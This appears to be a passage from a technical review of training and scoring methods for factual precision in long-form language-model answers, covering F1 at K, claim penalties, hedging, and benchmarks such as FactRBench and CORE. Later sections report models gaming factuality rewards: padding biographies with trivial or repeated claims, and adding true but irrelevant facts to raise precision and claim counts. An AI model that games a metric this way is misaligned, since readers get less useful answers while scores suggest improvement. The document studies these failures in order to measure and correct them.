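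Tan and colleagues' classifier, trained on internal activations, suggests this is partly possible. The main results for LoGU, CURE, LoVeC and the other methods here don't separate repeated errors from varying ones, so it's unclear how many repeated errors these methods catch. The improvement from combining LoVeC with LUQ is at best indirect evidence.

The gains also need independent confirmation, given that FactAlign didn't improve biographies in Amatya and colleagues' smaller-scale test.

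### What outside evidence costs

Checking claims requires a lot of searching and reading. Li and colleagues measured about 52 searches and 56,000 input tokens per answer for FActScore, and 33 searches and 334,000 to 336,000 tokens for VeriScore. Even with checks run in parallel, each answer took nearly 11 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for their own reward. The fact-checking delay is acceptable for a fixed dataset but slow for reinforcement learning, which scores new answers throughout training. Their preparation took 20 hours, but a developer can reuse the results in later training runs.

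The reference text also has gaps, especially about obscure people, where models make the most mistakes. LoGU uses FActScore's two-way verdict, so a true claim that the passages don't mention probably counts as a failure, and the model learns to treat it as uncertain. CURE gives inconclusive claims a confidence of around 0.5. Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning leaves them out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data. The last two approaches seem better for little-known subjects.

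#### Lucky guesses

Fact-checking doesn't distinguish true claims the model knew from lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses the birth years of 100 obscure botanists and gets 10 right. LoGU's good versions would state those 10 years without a hedge. If GPT-4o turns one in six of the 90 wrong years into a hedge, about the rate for an average Mistral biography, then 15 become hedges and the other 75 are removed. Of the 25 training answers that still mention a birth year, 10 (40%) would state it without a hedge, although only 10% of the model's guesses were right.

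The DPO stage partly corrects this by marking the original answers, with their wrong years, as worse than the good versions. The problem should be smaller for numerical confidences if the wrong guesses stay in the training data, because the model would then learn that such claims usually deserve a low score.

Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on new facts increased hallucination. One of their own experiments is consistent with this. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on checked answers from Mistral-7B, which may include true claims that Llama hadn't learned, and precision on biographies fell from 51.9% to 46.8%. Fine-tuning on Llama's own checked answers raised it to 58.5%. DPO closed most of the gap between the two sources, reaching 69.2% with Mistral's answers and 71.4% with Llama's. The source of the answers mattered much less on LongFact and WildHallu.

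A developer could combine fact-checking with agreement, keeping a claim as a plain statement only if it passes the fact-check and appears in most samples. The Copenhagen claim would fail the fact-check. The Uppsala claim is true but appears in only one of ten samples, so the developer would hedge it in the training data to avoid teaching the model to state a lucky guess as fact.

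## Factual precision against informativeness

A language model can raise its factual precision without correcting any mistakes, by writing less, replacing exact statements with vague ones, or repeating things that are almost certainly true. A developer who measures only precision will count all of these as improvements.

The biography of Ottilie Vrancken, the imaginary chemist from the section on scoring, shows what gets lost. Suppose that only her birthplace is false. As a program lowers its cut-off on the support rate, it keeps more of her five claims:

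| Lowest support rate kept | Claim added | Precision | Recall | F1 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Profession | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | Birth year | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | Teaching post | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | Birthplace (false) | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | Award | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |

Recall is the share of her four true claims that the program keeps. The last column combines precision and recall with a formula given below. Keeping everything gives a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/4. Keeping only the claims that at least half of the samples support raises precision to 3/3 but lowers recall to 3/4, because the award is true but appears in only one of the ten samples.

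### Measuring what an answer leaves out

The simplest remedy is to report the number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, as Tian and colleagues did for FactTune. With the majority cut-off, Vrancken's biography goes from four correct claims and one incorrect claim to three correct and none incorrect. These counts don't require a list of what the answer should contain, but they rise when an extractor splits text more finely, so a fair comparison needs the same extractor throughout.

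A developer can also plot the error rate against the share of claims kept. For Vrancken, the error rate is 0 when the program keeps up to 60% of the claims, 25% at 80% and 20% at 100%. Developers can use these curves to compare methods at every cut-off, as Goren and colleagues did when they tested Selective Abstraction against deletion. But the curve covers only claims in the original answer, so facts the model left out don't count as losses.

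Measuring that kind of omission requires a reference list of facts. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built FactRBench, a benchmark with such lists for 1,096 real questions. For the 649 questions from chatbot users, they pooled every claim in four language models' answers that passed a check against Google results. For the 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they pooled the facts in several highly rated human answers. They left out questions with many legitimate answers, such as which ten restaurants in Tokyo are best. An answer's recall is the share of the list that it covers.

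| Model | Chatbot questions: precision / recall | Reddit questions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% / 77.1% | 80.7% / 16.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2% / 67.3% | 77.9% / 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.1% / 62.8% | 79.4% / 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3% / 54.3% | 55.4% / 12.7% |

On the chatbot questions, the first three models have almost the same precision but differ in recall by up to 14 points. GPT-4o's lead in recall is partly artificial because it was one of the four models that supplied the reference facts. Mistral and Qwen supplied none of those facts, and their recall still differs by 4.5 points.

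Recall is much lower on the Reddit questions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of human answers. Each list also pools several people's answers, so even a good answer from one person would probably miss much of it. These figures are useful for comparing models, but a recall of 17% doesn't mean that an answer left out five-sixths of what the reader needed.

A precise answer can contain little information. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked why English isn't the official language of the United States. It replied that the country has no federally mandated official language, but gave no reason. The answer scored 100% for precision and 33.7% for recall.

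### F1 at K

Most questions have no reference list. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes, it's usually impossible to write down every claim that an ideal long answer should include. Jerry Wei and colleagues, who created LongFact, therefore replaced the list with a number, $K$, which is how many supported claims count as enough. For an answer with $N$ claims, of which $S$ are supported,

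$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

The score is 0 if no claim is supported. If $S$ is at most $K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(N+K)$. The last column of Vrancken's table uses $K = 4$, so the full biography scores $8/9$, or 0.89.

The choice of $K$ greatly affects the score. *HalluLens* (2025) reports LongFact results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8%, but its F1 at $K = 64$ was only 73.5, which implies a recall of roughly 61%, or about 39 supported claims per answer.

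Researchers set $K$ in different ways:

- *VERISCORE* uses the median number of claims that the tested models' answers contain in each domain.
- Luo and colleagues use the median number of supported claims.
- *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100, and adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt.
- *Precise Information Control* gives the model a list of claims to include, so $K$ is simply the length of that list.

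A median $K$ depends on which models are compared, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models could move F1 at K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. A single $K$ is also too high for simple questions and too low for complex ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead. That seems the better default, since anyone can later calculate F1 at K from the numbers of supported and total claims.

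### When a claim is worth stating

Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a true claim and charges $\epsilon$ for every claim, true or false. A claim that has a probability $p$ of being true earns on average

$$p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)(-\epsilon) = p - \epsilon,$$

so stating it pays only when $p$ is greater than $\epsilon$. CURE's factuality reward has this form, with $\epsilon = 0.6$. At that price, a true claim gains 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so each false claim cancels one and a half true ones. A developer who thinks a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good would set $\epsilon$ to 0.9.

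Precision and F1 at K also have break-even points, though they move as the answer grows:

- Adding a claim raises expected precision only if $p$ is greater than the current precision, $S/N$. If every claim so far is true, nothing can improve the score, so the safest answer is a short one.
- While $S$ is below $K$, adding a claim raises expected F1 at K if $p$ is greater than $S/(N+K)$, which is half the current score. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 gains from any claim that is more than 30% likely to be true.
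- Once $S$ reaches $K$, recall can't rise further, and the break-even point jumps to about the current precision.

So a developer who tunes a model on F1 at K often rewards it for including claims that are more likely false than true. This is also why Vrancken's biography gets a higher F1 when it is kept whole. Under a score that deducts 0.6 points per claim, the majority cut-off does better, with $3 - 1.8 = 1.2$ points compared with $4 - 3 = 1.0$ for the whole biography.

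All these rules apply to the probability that a claim is true, which can be far from its raw support rate. The claim about Vrancken's award has a support rate of 0.1 because biographies rarely mention awards. If checked examples showed that 70% of such claims were true, the award would be worth stating at a charge of 0.6.

#### What hedging changes

Hedging adds a third option between stating a claim plainly and leaving it out. It helps only if it reduces the harm of a false claim by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a true one. Suppose "possibly" has this effect:

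| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Hedged | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 |

Hedging a claim is now better than omitting it when the claim is more than 25% likely to be true, and stating it plainly is better than hedging above 83%. If Vrancken's support rates were accurate probabilities, the program would state her profession and birth year plainly, hedge the teaching post and the birthplace, and still omit the award. Hedging would never be the best option if it halved both the gain and the loss, or if readers ignored the hedge.

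A reward for confidence scores can also go wrong by paying for claims that nobody needs. Liu and Wang tested a combined reward that gives each claim

$$z + \bigl(1 - (z-c)^2\bigr) - \epsilon,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A model that reports its confidence accurately, with $c = p$, earns $1 + p^2 - \epsilon$ on average. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, this is positive for every claim. Even a claim that the model knows to be false earns 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of 0. Without the constant 1, the claim would pay only if $p^2$ were greater than $\epsilon$, which means a probability above 77%. Liu and Wang's model had a different problem, as it became confident about nearly everything, but the arithmetic shows that adding a calibration term can cancel the charge for extra claims.

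### How precision changes with length

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These declines are small compared with the information gained. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words of the longest biographies were still true. Cutting those words would raise precision by four points but remove nearly four-fifths of the true claims. Under the break-even rule, that would make sense only if $\epsilon$ were about 0.9 or more.

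Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Earlier errors cause later ones.** They changed a correct detail in the first sentence, such as a birth date, and had the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over all later sentences it rose slightly.
- **A longer preceding text makes the model less accurate.** They asked for a 200-word section about the person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words changed the precision of the second only from 92.5% to 92.3%.
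- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Covering two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

The last explanation fits best. It also suggests that a word limit is a crude tool, because the right length depends on how much the model has learned about the subject and how many topics it can cover.

The first result seems to conflict with the DNA experiment in SALT, where corrupting earlier letters made later ones less accurate, but the rest of a biography depends little on the birth date. A wrong profession might have more effect, as with the engineer whom the model described as a composer, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment provides less evidence about errors of that kind.

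### Training for length or for agreement

A developer can also change length through training. ACPO's ablations compare several ways of choosing the preferred response, all with Phi-3. The last two columns are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the averages.

| Preferred response | Claims per biography | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85.3 | 42.9% | 37 | 49 |
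| Shortest | 10.6 | 42.8% | 5 | 6 |
| Longest | 97.6 | 41.3% | 40 | 57 |
| Agreement, no penalty for unshared sentences | 99.7 | 46.9% | 47 | 53 |
| Agreement, standard | 67.1 | 51.8% | 35 | 32 |
| Agreement, clusters of at least three sentences | 48.7 | 50.4% | 25 | 24 |

Training Phi-3 to prefer the shortest response removed almost nine-tenths of its claims but didn't change precision, so the model didn't learn from brevity alone which claims to drop. The standard method removed mostly false claims.

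Dropping the penalty lowers precision but leaves more true claims than any other version. Compared with the standard method, it adds about 33 claims per biography, of which 37% are true. By the break-even rule, those extra claims are worth having only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.37.

Requiring three similar sentences instead of two made the biographies shorter without making them more precise. About 56% of the roughly 18 claims removed were true, a slightly higher share than among the claims that stayed. Chen and colleagues point out that consistency is easier to maintain with fewer facts, so a stricter threshold tends to select shorter responses.

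They also tried to remove the effect of length from the training data. Phi-3's preferred responses tended to be shorter than its rejected ones, and Llama-3's tended to be longer, so each model could learn to favor shorter or longer responses as well as agreement. For this test, they used the five highest-scoring responses to each prompt as preferred and the five lowest-scoring as rejected, then replaced two of the rejected ones to bring the average lengths closer.

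| Model and test | Before balancing: precision (claims) | After balancing: precision (claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, biographies | 49.4% (64.3) | 50.6% (67.1) |
| Phi-3, LongFact | 85.1% (72.5) | 84.9% (75.2) |
| Llama-3, biographies | 57.3% (83.2) | 59.7% (68.0) |
| Llama-3, LongFact | 79.6% (150.6) | 81.4% (127.8) |

Balancing increased the number of claims for Phi-3 but reduced it for Llama-3, although Chen and colleagues say that it increases the number. We'd expect the drop for Llama-3 once its preferred responses were no longer the longer ones. On biographies, Llama-3 lost about seven true claims and eight false ones. For Phi-3, the original method, which uses only the best and worst response, still produced better biographies than the balanced version.

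#### CURE's two controls

Liu and Wang varied the penalty for each claim during training from 0 to 1, and the confidence threshold for keeping a claim in the final answer from 0 to 0.8. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best combinations of accuracy and recall. A penalty of 1 made the model too cautious, as expected, because a true claim then adds nothing to the reward and a false one subtracts 1, so no claim can raise the reward.

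The penalty affects which claims the model learns to make, while the threshold lets a developer trade recall for accuracy without retraining. If the confidences were perfectly calibrated, a threshold of 0.6 would match the penalty of 0.6, but Liu and Wang's main results use a stricter threshold of 0.8.

CURE's curves of accuracy against recall were better than those of the original Llama model and of the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, except at the extreme settings. The CURE paper describes the method's recall on FactRBench as competitive with the original model's, so its gains in accuracy didn't come mainly from saying less. However, each point on the curves combines recall on FactRBench with average accuracy on FactBench, LongFact and biographies, so the curves don't show how many true claims a particular threshold removes from a biography.

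### Inflating the score with trivial claims

Claim counts and F1 at K discourage short answers, but a model can score well on both with filler. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *CORE* by deliberately training models to produce filler. They wrote five example biographies full of obvious statements and five full of repetition, prompted Mistral-7B to generate more, and fine-tuned models on the results. Their correction, also called CORE, removes uninformative and repeated claims before calculating precision.

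| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to be uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 that contains little information about most people, yet it scored 28 points higher than the ordinary Mistral biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one true fact to repeat.

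CORE works in three steps:

1. The developer lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous".
2. A model estimates the probability of each extracted claim given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so "Vrancken was a person" gets a weight near 0 and an exact birth year gets a high one.
3. The program selects the claims with the largest total weight, without choosing two claims where one entails the other. At least a set share of the selected claims must also follow from the original text.

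Precision is then the share of the selected claims that are true. This also stops a model from hedging by listing every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, ordinary precision can be 50%, but CORE selects the combined claim and gives the answer a score of 0.

The correction can also lower the scores of ordinary text. On medical questions, it lowered the score of Mistral's normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. It also doesn't account for which facts matter most to the reader. A later paper, *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), addresses that problem by looking for errors in the important claims.

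#### True but beside the point

A claim can be specific, new and true without answering the question. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, apologised for having few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on precision, claim counts and F1 at K, which gives full recall for any $K$ true claims.

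This effect was measured by training Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of true claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
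| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on number | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on number | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and the number of true claims gave the highest precision but the lowest win rate, because the model added true but less relevant general statements. Adding relevance to that reward, with the same small weight on the number of true claims, brought the win rate back up to 51.8% but lowered precision by about seven points.

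Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone didn't make these answers shorter. This may be partly because the formula, $S/(N+1)$, gives 0.5 for one true claim and 0.98 for fifty. Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten responses did shorten the answers, reducing the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

Amatya and colleagues trained with the same reward for about a tenth as long and didn't reproduce the large gain in precision. They found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even in a version of the reward that included relevance. Such claims appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies from every method that wrote at length. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of everyday factual requests. These drops are upper limits, because only 55% of the removed claims were irrelevant in a manual check.

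Very short answers cause the opposite problem. FAITH's biographies were one short sentence each, and they had the highest precision in the comparison, 37.4%, but a recall of 1.9%. On the everyday requests, its precision was 10.1% when the researchers counted answers with no claims as 0, and 78.1% when they left those answers out. Researchers should therefore report precision together with the number of claims and how they treated empty answers.

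### What readers prefer

Most of the preferences in these studies came from language models and may differ from people's. GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to the related Qwen2.5-32B in 68% of comparisons, even though QwQ was less precise (38.3% compared with 51.4%). QwQ did give more supported claims (27.3 compared with 21.9), but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 in 55% of comparisons, although R1 was less precise and gave fewer supported claims. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language-model judges favour longer responses. Developers can therefore use a win rate to detect when answers have become less useful, but it is weak evidence that readers would accept more errors in return for more detail.

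Training for factuality may make answers less appealing to such judges. The FLAME paper reported that its training method, another of this kind, improved factuality without making answers less helpful. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it, the biographies were more precise than in the original study, but the win rate against a version without factuality training was 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%.

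The evidence from people is more limited. Human raters in the LoGU study found moderately hedged answers more helpful than heavily hedged ones, and participants in the RELIC study disagreed about whether to delete a detail that most samples left out. The preferences about vaguer text in the section on editing came from a language model.

The right balance probably depends on the use. Someone checking a patient's medication would accept many missing facts to avoid one false claim, while a historian looking for leads might want Vrancken's award mentioned even if it's doubtful. A developer could ask the intended readers how many true claims they would give up to avoid a false one, and set $\epsilon$ from their answers.
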